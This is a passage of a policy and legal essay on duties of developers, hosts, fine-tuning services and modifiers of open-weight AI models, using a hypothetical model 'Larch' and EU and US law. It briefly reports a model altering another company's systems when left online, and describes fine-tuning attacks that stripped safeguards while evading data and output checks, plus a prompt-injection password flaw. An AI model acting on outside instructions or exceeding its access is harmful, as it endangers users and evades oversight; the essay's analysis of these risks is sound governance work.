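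The choice of baseline can make a release look safer than it is. Buytaert would compare an open-weight model with closed models as well as with other tools people can get. But the host of a closed model can shut down accounts and repair safeguards, so the model is a fair baseline only while its host fails to control misuse. If criminals can get help with ransomware from a closed model today, its host may stop them next month. An open model with the same ability would then add a great deal to what they could do.

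Added risk has a more serious weakness when many developers publish one after another, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose, as before, that Larch raises the number of ransomware attacks from 200 a year to 210, and that a rule allows any release that would increase the current number by no more than 5%. Larch passes. If nine more models follow, each adding exactly 5%, the number reaches

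200 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 326.

That is 63% more attacks than at the start, though every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. The rule also gives developers a reason to let a competitor publish a similar model first, since their own would then be a small step rather than a large one.

Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and recommend considering the total risk as well as the added risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. A rule-maker could go further and fix the baseline at a particular date. If the limit were 240 attacks a year, the first three models would pass, but the fourth would fail because it would bring the total to about 243. The fourth developer could fairly complain that its model is no worse than the other three, which had used up the allowance. But the extra attacks would be just as real, and if the rule-maker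 made an exception for this developer, later ones could claim the same exception and the limit would have no effect.

### The Muse Spark releases

Meta's Muse Spark models show how these duties work when a company sets them itself. Meta launched the first as a closed model in April 2026 and said it hoped to open later versions, Fortune (2026) reported. It declined to publish the weights because of safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*, but later pledged to open a version.

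The dates of the Muse Spark 1.1 incident strengthen MacCarthy's case for testing version 1.2 just as rigorously. Version 1.1, also closed, went on sale on July 9. On August 5, Meta disclosed that the model had altered another company's systems after an outside contractor mistakenly left it connected to the internet. If Meta had published the weights on July 9, it could not have corrected everyone's copies four weeks later.

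Meta published the new weights on October 15 as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it gave the model additional safety training because the weights would be open. Meta also says it evaluated the model for the most severe risks and that the model met the thresholds in the company's own framework.

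Meta tested the model, which was part of what MacCarthy wanted, but Meta also wrote the thresholds and decided that the model had met them. It published detailed results in the model card and promised the full evaluation report for later. The full report should come before the release of open weights. The order matters less for a hosted model, because outsiders who find a mistake in the report can still get the model changed.

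The additional safety training is also the part that users can most easily remove. Meta's announcement describes "strong safeguards" but doesn't mention a test of a version without them, like the one OpenAI ran for gpt-oss. An outsider would need the results of such a test to judge whether Meta was right to publish.

Meta has kept a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, said it generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg). Security and commercial interest both favor keeping the model closed, so we can infer little from the decision about how much weight Meta gives to either.

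### When to keep a model closed

*Beyond the Binary* and AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. *Beyond the Binary* says developers should publish only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. It warns that people may not discover a model is dangerous until after its release, when it is too late. The AI Frontiers essay would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk. Otherwise, it argues, everyone will have to rent capable AI from a few companies.

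The essay is right that invented probabilities can justify almost anything. In the Larch calculation, two months of tests are worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is 5%. At 1%, the tests would prevent a loss of only 6, and the delay would be a waste. Someone who wants to stop open models could always choose the higher probability.

But requiring confident evidence before any restriction works badly for a release that can't be undone, because much of the evidence arrives afterward. The essay also claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. For hacking, that claim is hard to defend now that several companies' models have broken into real systems during tests in 2026.

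A rule-maker should need more evidence to impose a heavier burden. Weak evidence of danger can justify a two-month delay for tests, but a permanent ban needs much better evidence. AI Frontiers accepts part of this, since its essay would, if necessary, require outside evaluation before release, a report to a government institute and a written explanation of the decision to publish. These duties would have improved the Muse Spark release without preventing it.

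Buytaert's test for blocking a release is at the other end of the range. It requires that the model make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger. He counts mass casualties or something comparable as catastrophic, but not fraud or ordinary abuse. Even then, he would block a release only if safeguards in products and rules about their use couldn't prevent the harm in time. His test would probably not block a Larch that helped beginners write ransomware, since most ransomware attacks are not catastrophic in this sense.

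Larch's developer can still have a duty to withhold the model, even if the government shouldn't have the power to block it. Buytaert's test limits what a government may forbid, and a government has good reasons to be cautious about stopping publication. The developer knows more about the model and can hold it back without forcing anyone else to do anything.

The second part of the test depends on where people would go instead. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) worries that restrictions push people toward foreign providers and unsupervised systems, especially in countries that can't train their own models. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their staff used forbidden AI tools.

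MacCarthy responds to this kind of argument by saying that a ban could apply to the sites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them. Some people would still get the model, but most businesses wouldn't bother with one they could find only on the dark web.

Both arguments apply better to models already in circulation. People can smuggle chips and use forbidden tools because these things already exist and someone will supply them. If a developer never publishes Larch's weights, the only way to get them is to steal them. Blocking Larch would then fail mainly if another developer published something just as capable. Gomes is right that no single country can prevent this, so the second part of Buytaert's test is hardest to meet when competitors are only a few months behind.

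Toh and Jain propose a more general rule. They would sort AI systems into three tiers and keep the weights of top-tier systems closed, allowing access only to approved organisations for approved purposes. A system's tier would be set by the highest of its ratings on four factors: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences could be where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. They would prefer an independent body to assign the tiers, so that developers don't rate their own systems.

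This rule would keep many more models closed than Buytaert's. A system that works for long periods with authority to take outside actions gets a 3 on the 0-to-4 scale for independence, which pushes it toward the top tier even if its other abilities are moderate. Meta built Muse Spark Open for long tasks with many steps, so agents that run on it could easily get that score. Toh and Jain would also move a model up a tier, at least provisionally, if someone shows that its safeguards can be removed, which on present evidence is true of nearly every open-weight model.

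The top tier includes models "at or near the frontier", a ranking that changes whenever someone releases a better model. A model that belongs there today may be unremarkable in a year without having become any safer. A frontier model could also be harmless, if its lead is in something like translation. A rule that keeps models closed should therefore specify which dangerous abilities justify the restriction and what evidence would allow a developer to publish the weights later.

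## Setting the duties that continue after release and dividing them

After day 0, Larch's developer has to watch for trouble, investigate it, correct the model, warn people, withdraw the model if necessary and report serious problems, however it released the model. Most of these tasks require a means of control that a developer can lose at release, so a host and a publisher have to do different things to meet the same duty.

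| Duty | Lever it requires | Hosted model | Fine-tuning service | Open weights, for copies that others hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch | Seeing use | Scan traffic for misuse and malfunctions | Also test each customer's version before anyone uses it | Read public reports and test popular modified versions |
| Investigate | Seeing use, to find out who was affected | Reproduce the fault and search the logs | Also compare the customer's version with the original | Reproduce the fault on its own copy and ask hosts to search their logs |
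| Correct | Changing the model | Replace it for everyone | Correct the original, then retrain and retest each version | Publish corrected weights and a test for the fault |
| Warn | Notice | Write to customers at risk | Write to each customer, who must tell its own users | Post a public warning and write to every known host |
| Withdraw | Withdrawing the model or refusing a user | Switch off the model, a feature or an account | Switch off the affected versions | Take down its own download page and ask other sites to do the same |
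| Report | None | Tell the authorities and other developers | The same | The same |

A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer has to search users' traffic, close their accounts, replace their copies or switch them off, because it can't. But any developer can read the reports people send it, reproduce a fault, publish a warning, issue a corrected version and tell the authorities, since none of this requires access to anyone else's computer.

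Issuing corrections is the most expensive of these tasks, and no company can do it forever. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub, advises developers to set clear criteria for retiring support. Larch's developer could promise on day 0 to issue corrections for three years, so that people building on the model know how long they can rely on them. After that, the developer should still read reports and pass on warnings about severe dangers, which costs very little.

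Hosts can withdraw a model after release, but they may have to withdraw more than the problem requires. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its Claude models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The order didn't concern a flaw like Larch's, but a host that finds such a flaw and has no finer control will also have to choose between disabling the model for everyone and leaving it running. Hosts should therefore build switches for particular features before they need them.

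### When harmless training weakens a safeguard

Some fine-tuning services let customers control more than the training examples. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's service, Tinker, whose customers can bring their own training procedures and formulas for scoring the model as it learns. The provider still runs the resulting model and can shut it down.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Larch refuses 98 of 100 dangerous test requests before the insurer fine-tunes it on thousands of polite letters, and 81 afterwards. The insurer had no reason to expect this drop and can't examine the weights to find out why. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out that a modifier who works through an API may be worse at finding and fixing such problems than one who has the weights, and that the original developer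 is unlikely to predict what every modification will do.

But Larch's developer can test every version after training instead of having to predict anything. Putting the same 100 requests to each of the 400 customers' versions produces 40,000 answers, which is a small job for a company that has just trained 400 models.

The developer must therefore run the test and tell the insurer the result. It should repair the safeguard before anyone uses the new version, or restrict the version to a setting where the weakness can do little harm. The insurer must honestly describe what the version is for. It must also test what only an insurer understands, such as whether the letters state the terms of a policy correctly. If the developer says the version isn't safe enough for a public chatbot and the insurer uses it in one anyway, the insurer has breached a duty of its own. The developer should then switch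 the version off, since it can see the traffic.

Even after passing the test and doing everything else right, the developer has to keep watching the version in use. *Beyond the Binary* warns that standard evaluations often miss the damage that well-meaning users do to safeguards. Customers with bad intentions are even harder to catch. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers secretly trained GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions, evading checks on the training data and on the model's inputs and outputs.

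*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, proposes settling such disputes by running the same tests on the original model and the modified one. If only the modified model fails, the modification is to blame. By that test the insurer is responsible for the lost refusals, which seems harsh because a safeguard that polite letters can weaken was fragile to begin with. But in their own examples, Hacker and Holweg clear the original provider only on the assumption that it no longer controls the modified model and has instructed users adequately. A developer that runs the insurer's version on its own servers doesn't meet the first condition.

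If the insurer instead downloads Larch and trains it on its own computers, only the insurer can run the test before using its version, so it must do so. The developer must give the insurer the test requests, the original model's score and a clear warning that ordinary training can weaken the safeguards.

### Rules for people who modify models

Williams and colleagues compare three ways for governments to deal with modifiers, whom they call downstream developers.

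A government could regulate modifiers directly by making them register, test what they have built, replace safeguards they have damaged and report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. But there are many modifiers, from students to multinational companies. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organizations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year. Not all of these organizations will have modified a model, but no regulator could properly inspect even a tenth of them.

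Alternatively, a government could require the original developers to manage the risk, for example by screening customers, limiting how much further training customers may do and watching for forbidden kinds of training. This keeps the number of regulated companies small. However, cautious developers may forbid harmless modifications too, and many of these duties are impractical for open weights. A developer could also get around the rules by setting up a subsidiary to do the training that the parent company is forbidden to do. Williams and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by assigning responsibility to whoever has economic authority over the work.

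The remaining option is to publish voluntary guidance or clarify how negligence law applies to modifiers, without adding new rules. This is cheap and flexible, but modifiers can ignore guidance, and lawsuits come after the harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, rules for original developers that take modifications into account, and duties for modifiers later if evidence shows they are needed. In their sketch, those later duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had some other reason to believe the risk might have become unacceptable. The modifier would then have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had addressed the risk.

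The filter works well for someone who strips a model's safeguards on purpose, but less well for the insurer that trains a downloaded Larch and alters the safeguards without knowing it. The insurer can stay outside the rules as long as it never runs the test. Williams and colleagues would count an explicit warning from the original developer as a reason to believe the risk had grown, but a general warning that any training may weaken safeguards would apply to every modifier of Larch. A better rule would require a short test from anyone who offers the public a modified version of a regulated model, whatever they already know about it.

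Hacker and Holweg, of the European University Viadrina and the University of Oxford, would scale a modifier's obligations with how extensive the modification is and how severe and likely the resulting harm could be. Severity and likelihood matter because small changes can be dangerous. In their example, connecting a model to documents about nuclear safety doesn't change the weights but could still count as a substantial modification.

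Both factors are useful for the insurer. If a dozen clerks use its version to draft letters, the lost refusals hardly matter. If the insurer puts the same version on its public website, anybody can try to get dangerous answers out of it, and the insurer should take much more care. We can use the two factors to judge how much care a modification needs, but not who has to take it. To settle that, Hacker and Holweg say each party must do what is possible, reasonable and appropriate given its control over the system. Under this standard, the original developer's duties don't shrink merely because a modifier has acquired some.

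### Hosts and product builders

When someone gains a means of control that the developer has lost, any duty that depends on it should pass to them. A third-party host gains nearly all the means of control over the copies it runs, so it should have most of the duties that the developer has on its own service.

Partnership on AI makes developers and product builders mainly responsible for monitoring misuse and gives hosts and modifiers a supporting role. That role suits a host that only offers files for download, since it can't see how people use them, but not one that runs the model. Partnership on AI says that companies running models have more direct control over use and should monitor it. Treating the two kinds of host separately would be clearer.

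Some governments may go further and hold hosts liable. Lawfare reported that by September 2026 the Trump administration was again considering liability for US companies that host Chinese models. This has some appeal because American courts can reach the hosts but not most of the developers. Still, a host can't be expected to find every flaw in a model somebody else trained. Liability is much easier to justify when the host has ignored a published warning or skipped a test that the developer supplied.

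A company that sells an office assistant built on Larch decides whether the assistant can read the customer's passwords. On day 60, the company can remove that access within an hour without changing the model. This is the fastest protection available against this flaw, and the developer of an open-weight Larch can't provide it.

Some faults belong to the product builder alone. Hacker and Holweg describe an assistant for factory maintenance that looks up outdated manuals and gives workers dangerous instructions. A better model wouldn't fix the problem if the manuals were still outdated.

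Modifiers who publish their versions should name the model they started from, pass on its warnings, and check whether flaws in the original are also in their versions. This takes little work, but modifiers can't do most of it unless the developer has given them the necessary information. The developer therefore owes everyone downstream a description of known flaws, tests they can run, and a monitored contact address.

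### One shared duty or several full ones

A rule-maker can give duties to several parties in two ways. It could set a single duty to protect people from Larch's flaw and give each party a share of the work, or it could give each party a full duty to make whatever it controls safe.

Suppose that the work is shared. The developer trains the correction, the host installs it, and the product builder switches its assistant to the new version. If each does its part 90% of the time, and independently of the others, the customer is protected

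0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of the time.

The arrangement keeps costs down because no two parties do the same work. But if the host does nothing, the customer's passwords still leak, and the developer and the product builder can both truthfully say they did their share.

Now suppose that each has a full duty. The developer corrects the model, the host blocks the words that trigger the flaw, and the product builder takes away access to the passwords. Any one of these would protect the customer, so all three have to fail before the passwords leak. With the same figures, the customer is protected

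1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 99.9% of the time.

That figure is too high because the failures aren't independent. All three parties learn about the flaw from the same warning. If that warning has a 10% chance of being late or inaccurate, and nobody can act without a timely, accurate one, protection falls to about 90%.

Full duties also leave out work that falls outside every party's control. Someone has to find out which of the 900 public versions of Larch have the flaw and tell hosts about one another's failed repairs, but a host can make its own service safe without doing either. The developer should do this work because it made the model and knows most about it. So each party should have a full duty over what it controls, and the developer should also have to coordinate the response. Hosts and product builders will pay for some precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, which is a reason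 to limit the overlapping duties to serious flaws.

### Larch from day 60 to day 90

With the duties divided in this way, the response to the password flaw would go as follows.

| | Hosted model | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First day | The developer confirms the flaw, switches off agent use and tells customers to change their passwords | The developer does the same for all 400 versions, and customers warn their own users | The developer warns hosts and the public and takes down the flawed file. Hosts suspend agent use. Product builders cut off access to passwords |
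| First week | The developer searches its logs for thefts, then tests and installs the corrected model | The developer corrects the original and starts retraining the versions that handle the most passwords | The developer publishes corrected weights and a test for the flaw. Hosts install the weights. Modifiers run the test |
| First month | The developer reports what went wrong and why its tests missed it | The developer retrains and retests the other versions, and customers check that theirs still work | Modifiers repair or remove their versions. The developer tests the popular ones. Download sites label those that fail |
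| What remains undone | Passwords stolen before day 60 | The same, and versions whose owners don't reply | The same, and private copies, private modified versions and abandoned products |

On the first day, the host faces its hardest decision, which is whether to filter the attack or switch off agent use. A filter that blocks the known wording might let customers keep using Larch as an agent, but attackers can vary the wording. The developer should rely on a filter only if it has tested variations and the filter catches them. Otherwise it has to switch off agent use for the week, though customers can still use Larch for work that involves no outside pages or passwords.

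Logs will show only some of the thefts. If the developer keeps logs for 30 days, on day 60 it can see back only to day 30, and it will never know what happened before that. So it should tell every agent customer to change their passwords, not just those whose data the logs show being stolen.

If the fine-tuning developer deleted its customers' training examples to protect their privacy, it needs to get them again before it can retrain. If 380 customers cooperate and 20 never answer, the developer should leave those 20 customers' versions switched off. Those customers lose a service they may have paid for, but nobody's passwords are at risk.

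The publisher of open weights has to decide how much to say about a flaw. In software security, people who find a flaw usually give the vendor time to fix it before they announce it, a practice that Thinking Machines compares to giving defenders early access to a new model. A host can fix Larch before describing the flaw, but a publisher has to tell the people who hold copies so that they can fix them, and attackers can read the same announcement. The publisher can send the exact pattern to hosts privately and warn the public only that nobody should let Larch read outside pages while it has access to passwords. Attackers will probably work out the rest before long, so the hosts need to move quickly.

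The 900 public versions are too many to treat alike. If 50 of them account for nine-tenths of the downloads, the developer should test those 50 itself and publish the results. For the rest, it can publish the test and write to whoever posted them. It can also list the hosts that have installed the correction, which puts some pressure on the others to install it. Naming the hosts that haven't would add pressure, but it would also help attackers find targets.

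Even with good cooperation, a large share of use would remain uncorrected on day 90, as in the earlier example where the correction reached 71%. The developer hasn't breached its duty merely because uncorrected copies exist, but it must still keep the warning posted, read reports and help late arrivals, such as the large host that offers on day 75 to install the correction everywhere.

If a flaw helped criminals write ransomware, Larch's developer would have to spend the month differently, because the criminals wouldn't install the correction. Tse and colleagues say that when a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the response has to shift from the model to everything around it. The developer would spend its time telling security companies what kinds of attack to expect and helping them prepare.

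### How a schedule fails

Duties that begin when a company learns of a problem give it a reason not to look for one. Hacker and Holweg describe a 2013 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act on defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them. That rule is fair to a company that couldn't have known, but it also protects one that never reads the reports it receives. A schedule of duties should therefore require minimum checks, such as a test of every fine-tuned version, and set a deadline for answering outside reports. It should also treat a developer that finds and reports its own flaw more leniently than one that waits for somebody else to find it, because otherwise testing would add to the developer's legal risk.

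Too much monitoring can also harm people. Williams and colleagues worry that duties to monitor modifications will encourage widespread surveillance, particularly if companies have to store chat logs for long periods to prove that they complied. Testing models instead of watching people would avoid some of this. The developer can find out that the insurer's version no longer refuses some requests that the original refused, without reading customers' conversations. But testing won't reveal which customer is planning a crime, so some scanning of traffic is still necessary. The host can scan automatically, keep only what the scan flags, and delete the rest after a short fixed period. Publishers of weights shouldn't have to monitor private use at all. Requiring this would push them to build tracking into the software people run at home, and would destroy the privacy that is one of the main reasons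 for running a model there.

Duties are harder to set for small modifiers. A student who posts a version of Larch can't run a security team, and heavy duties would make such people stop publishing or, more likely, ignore the rules. Hacker and Holweg would let small firms use simpler checks and ready-made documentation templates, but would keep their liability for harm the same. Exempting modifiers by size would be a mistake. Williams and colleagues list the modifier's number of employees as one possible criterion, but a rule that relied on it would miss a single person who strips a model's safeguards and posts the result. The student with a harmless version should only have to name the original model, pass on warnings and take the version down if it proves dangerous. Someone who has removed the safeguards from a very capable model should have to meet the full standard, and shouldn't publish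 the model if they can't.

The most familiar failure is that each party blames another. Suppose an office assistant leaks a customer's passwords on day 100. The product builder blames the host, which blames the modifier whose version it was running. The modifier blames Larch's developer, which replies that it published a correction on day 67. Each of them may be telling the truth. Partnership on AI cites studies suggesting that responsibilities go unmet in this way when many parties build on one another's work. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when people modify open weights for harmful purposes.

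With a schedule, the customer would at least know which company to go to first. The company that sold the assistant should have to respond to the complaint, stop the leak and find out where the fault came from, whoever turns out to have caused it. Comparing the original model with the modified one will often show who did. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of original models for this purpose, and would presume that a provider which hadn't deposited its model was at fault unless it could show otherwise. The comparison is easier with open weights, because anyone who kept a copy of the original can run it, whereas the host of a closed model may have retired the original.

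In the day-100 case, the comparison would show that the original Larch had the flaw and that the modifier's version inherited it. That doesn't clear the modifier, who had the developer's test for a month and didn't run it, or the host, which read the warning and kept the old version running.

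## Checking the result against existing law

The customer whose passwords leaked on day 100 can't sue under a schedule of duties that no legislature has adopted. But several existing laws already tie a developer's duties, or what it has to pay, to the control it keeps. These laws define control quite differently, and a developer can avoid some of them by keeping less control.

### Control after sale in EU product liability law

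The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage that their defective products do to people, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

Software is a product under the new directive. The recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles, include AI systems and cover software whether people run it on a device or use it through the cloud. Hosted and downloaded versions of Larch should therefore both count as products. A publisher could argue that weights on their own are information, which the recitals exclude along with source code. That argument looks weak once someone runs the weights as part of a working system, but courts haven't had a chance to consider it.

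Article 4 defines "manufacturer's control" in two ways. A manufacturer controls a change to its product, such as an added component, if it makes the change itself or authorizes or consents to someone else making it. It also has control while it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", directly or through a third party.

Being able to supply an update is an easy test to meet. Larch's publisher can't install anything on a stranger's laptop, but it can supply corrected weights, so on a literal reading it still controls Larch on day 60. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer isn't liable for a missing security update if supplying or installing it was beyond its control, for example because the owner never installed an update that the manufacturer had supplied. This is very close to the duty a publisher would still have under "ought implies can", except that the recitals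 state that the directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates. It only makes failing to provide them more expensive.

Control also determines how long a manufacturer is responsible for new defects. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. A second defense covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available. The relevant period for that defense includes the time when the manufacturer still had control. Member states may abolish this defense for some products.

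Suppose Larch has another weakness that no existing method could have revealed on day 0, and that on day 200 a university publishes a method that can. A host still controls the model then, so it can no longer plead that nobody could have found the weakness. A publisher that can still issue corrected weights is in the same position. Deciding to stop issuing them wouldn't help, because the definition of control depends on ability rather than willingness. But a publisher that had kept neither the weights nor the staff to retrain them could argue that its control ended before day 200.

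Control matters much less for the password flaw. The flaw has been in Larch since training, and a researcher found it with existing methods, so neither defense is likely to work, no matter how the developer released the model.

The type of damage is a bigger obstacle for the customer. The directive compensates people for death, injury, property damage and the destruction or corruption of private data. The recitals distinguish a data leak from destroyed data, and neither a privacy infringement nor a purely financial loss triggers liability by itself. So a customer whose passwords leak has no claim under the directive until a thief uses them to do something like delete the only copies of the family photographs. (EU data protection law may offer a claim for the leak itself.)

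Once there is such damage, the developer can't reduce its liability by blaming the thief. The recitals give a nearly identical example, in which a third party exploits a security vulnerability and liability is not reduced. A court may still reduce the award if the customer negligently failed to install the correction.

Victims of ransomware written with Larch's help would do worse. Many of them are companies, which the directive doesn't compensate. The others would have to show that Larch lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, taking reasonably foreseeable use into account. The recitals count some misuse as reasonably foreseeable, but their examples are children and people who lose concentration at a machine. The directive therefore protects people much better from a malfunctioning model than from a working one used by a criminal.

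### Open source and modified products

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Software given away for free doesn't automatically qualify, because a company can give it away for commercial reasons. Asking users for personal data generally counts as commercial too, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or its compatibility with other software. A university that posts a model for other researchers probably falls outside the directive. Moonshot, which publishes Kimi and sells access to it, probably doesn't qualify for the exclusion, though a court would have to decide whether the free copies are part of the paid business. The recitals also describe open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, which many open-weight releases don't provide.

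This exclusion does not depend on control. It exempts a nonprofit that could update every copy of its model overnight, but not a company that has lost track of its copies. If a business builds the nonprofit's model into a product, the business alone is liable for the model's defects.

A fine-tuning service is a fairly easy case. Larch's developer does the training, so the 400 customer versions stay within its control. The developer can't defend itself by proving that the insurer's polite letters weakened a safeguard that had worked on day 0.

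The first half of the definition of control could make publishers of open weights liable for defects that strangers introduce. Most open licenses expressly permit modification, and if that permission amounts to consent, every fine-tuned copy is within the publisher's control. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the connection of an added component merely by making it possible or failing to forbid it, but they contain no similar statement about modifications. Courts will probably avoid treating a license's permission as consent, but the text allows that reading.

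Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. Product safety rules can set the threshold for "substantial". Where they don't, the change must create, alter or increase a hazard, and must also change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment. Oddly, this means that if Larch's developer wrote on day 0 that people would strip the safeguards, whoever strips them may not count as a manufacturer. The modifier is liable only if the developer didn't foresee the change. A rule that bases duties on control would make the modifier liable in both cases.

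A modifier can also escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This defence makes sense for a bicycle with a new seat and a cracked frame. But fine-tuning can slightly change all of a model's weights, so the modifier in the day-100 case could show that the flaw came from the original Larch but would struggle to identify an unaffected part.

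The customer doesn't have to resolve any of this before claiming. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the customer can recover the whole sum from any one of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. A developer also can't use a license to disclaim liability to an injured person, because the directive gives such terms no effect. These rules treat compensation much like the arrangement in which each party has a full duty over what it controls.

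### The American duty to warn after a sale

Under section 10 of the US Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a seller or distributor is liable for harm that results from its failure to warn after a sale, if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Restatement in 1998. A restatement isn't law until courts adopt it.

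In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire had to predict whether the state's highest court would recognize a duty to warn after sale. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell off the back of a golf car at a racetrack. The manufacturer, Textron, had put its only warning about riding there on the dashboard, where a person on the back wouldn't see it. The judge cited decisions from more than a dozen other jurisdictions that recognized the duty, predicted that New Hampshire would join them, and let the claim go forward.

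Section 10 has four conditions, all of which the injured person must prove:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, of a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people it would warn and can reasonably assume they don't know of the risk.
- A warning can reach those people effectively, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

In *Jenks*, the dealer that bought the car had asked Textron for replacement decals, so Textron could identify the owner. A lawyer had written to Textron in 2003 about a death in a similar fall, and Textron's assistant general counsel apparently didn't pass the letter on. Since the first condition includes what a seller should know, not knowing about a risk because it ignored such a letter is a poor defense.

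For Larch, the conditions make the duty to warn depend on how easily the developer can reach people. A host could plausibly have to write to its customers on day 60, and a publisher to the third-party hosts it can identify. But a developer may have no way to identify someone running the model on their own laptop. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, a law firm's guide to New Jersey law, notes a similar problem for sellers, who may not know who bought a product or may lose track of it after a resale. On a strict reading of section 10, a developer that can't identify a user doesn't have to post even a public notice for that user, although posting one takes almost no effort. The residual duty proposed for Larch is rightly more demanding here. It is also uncertain whether American courts would treat a free model as a product.

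The condition about identifying users is the weak point. A developer that never asks who is downloading its model has fewer people it must warn, which is a smaller version of the incentive to give up control. But the rule also depends on what a reasonable person would do, and a court could decide that a reasonable publisher of a risky model would have kept a contact list.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. These rules govern what developers do before an injury, whereas product liability law decides who pays after one. They depend heavily on the amount of computing used in training, for which Gomes describes two thresholds. Above 10²³ operations, a model that generates text, images or video will usually count as general-purpose. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that the model has "systemic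 risk", meaning its abilities could cause large-scale harm.

Below the second threshold, developers that release models openly have lighter duties. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source license, along with its weights and information about its architecture and use, doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption makes some sense because the public can already inspect the model. But the companies that build on it have no host to ask for help, so they may need good documentation the most.

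The exemption from documentation no longer applies once a model has systemic risk. The developer then has the full set of duties no matter how it releases the model, including evaluating it, reducing its systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against cyberattack. This is close to MacCarthy's demand for equal testing, though the same standard can be harder to meet for a developer that publishes its model, because it won't be able to filter answers or close accounts afterward.

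A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers that sign the chapter promise to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them. The promise should end at publication, because guarding a file that anyone can download is pointless. Publishing therefore also saves the developer the entire cost of guarding the weights, which can be considerable for a model that foreign governments would like to steal.

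The Act treats modifiers more leniently. Williams and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the law needed to be clearer about when a modifier becomes a "provider", the Act's term for a developer with duties. They added that the EU's AI Office expected very few modifiers to qualify. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, published in July 2025, a modifier counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

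That is a very high threshold. Suppose Larch's developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. For a given model, the computing needed for ordinary training rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so a modifier would have to train Larch on about

20 trillion ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 trillion tokens

to reach it. The researchers who tried to restore dangerous biological knowledge to filtered models used about 300 million tokens, or 22,000 times fewer. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples, at a cost of under 20 cents, were enough to compromise the safeguards of a hosted OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service. He calls this a blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications need almost no computing.

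The threshold keeps thousands of harmless modifiers out of a law meant for companies that train large models, and it is easy to check. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of danger when the modification removes a safeguard. The requirement proposed earlier for Larch, that anyone who offers the public a modified version of a regulated model run a short test on it, would catch much of what the AI Act misses.

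### California's vetoed bill and the laws that followed

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to build in the ability to shut it down fully. The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the training, the model and its modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them. A developer that released its model would therefore not have had to shut down copies controlled by others.

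The bill's other main duty didn't have that limit. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Derivatives included versions fine-tuned by other people, unless the modifier used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million and so became the responsible developer. If a student had stripped the safeguards for $200, the original developer would still have been responsible for the result.

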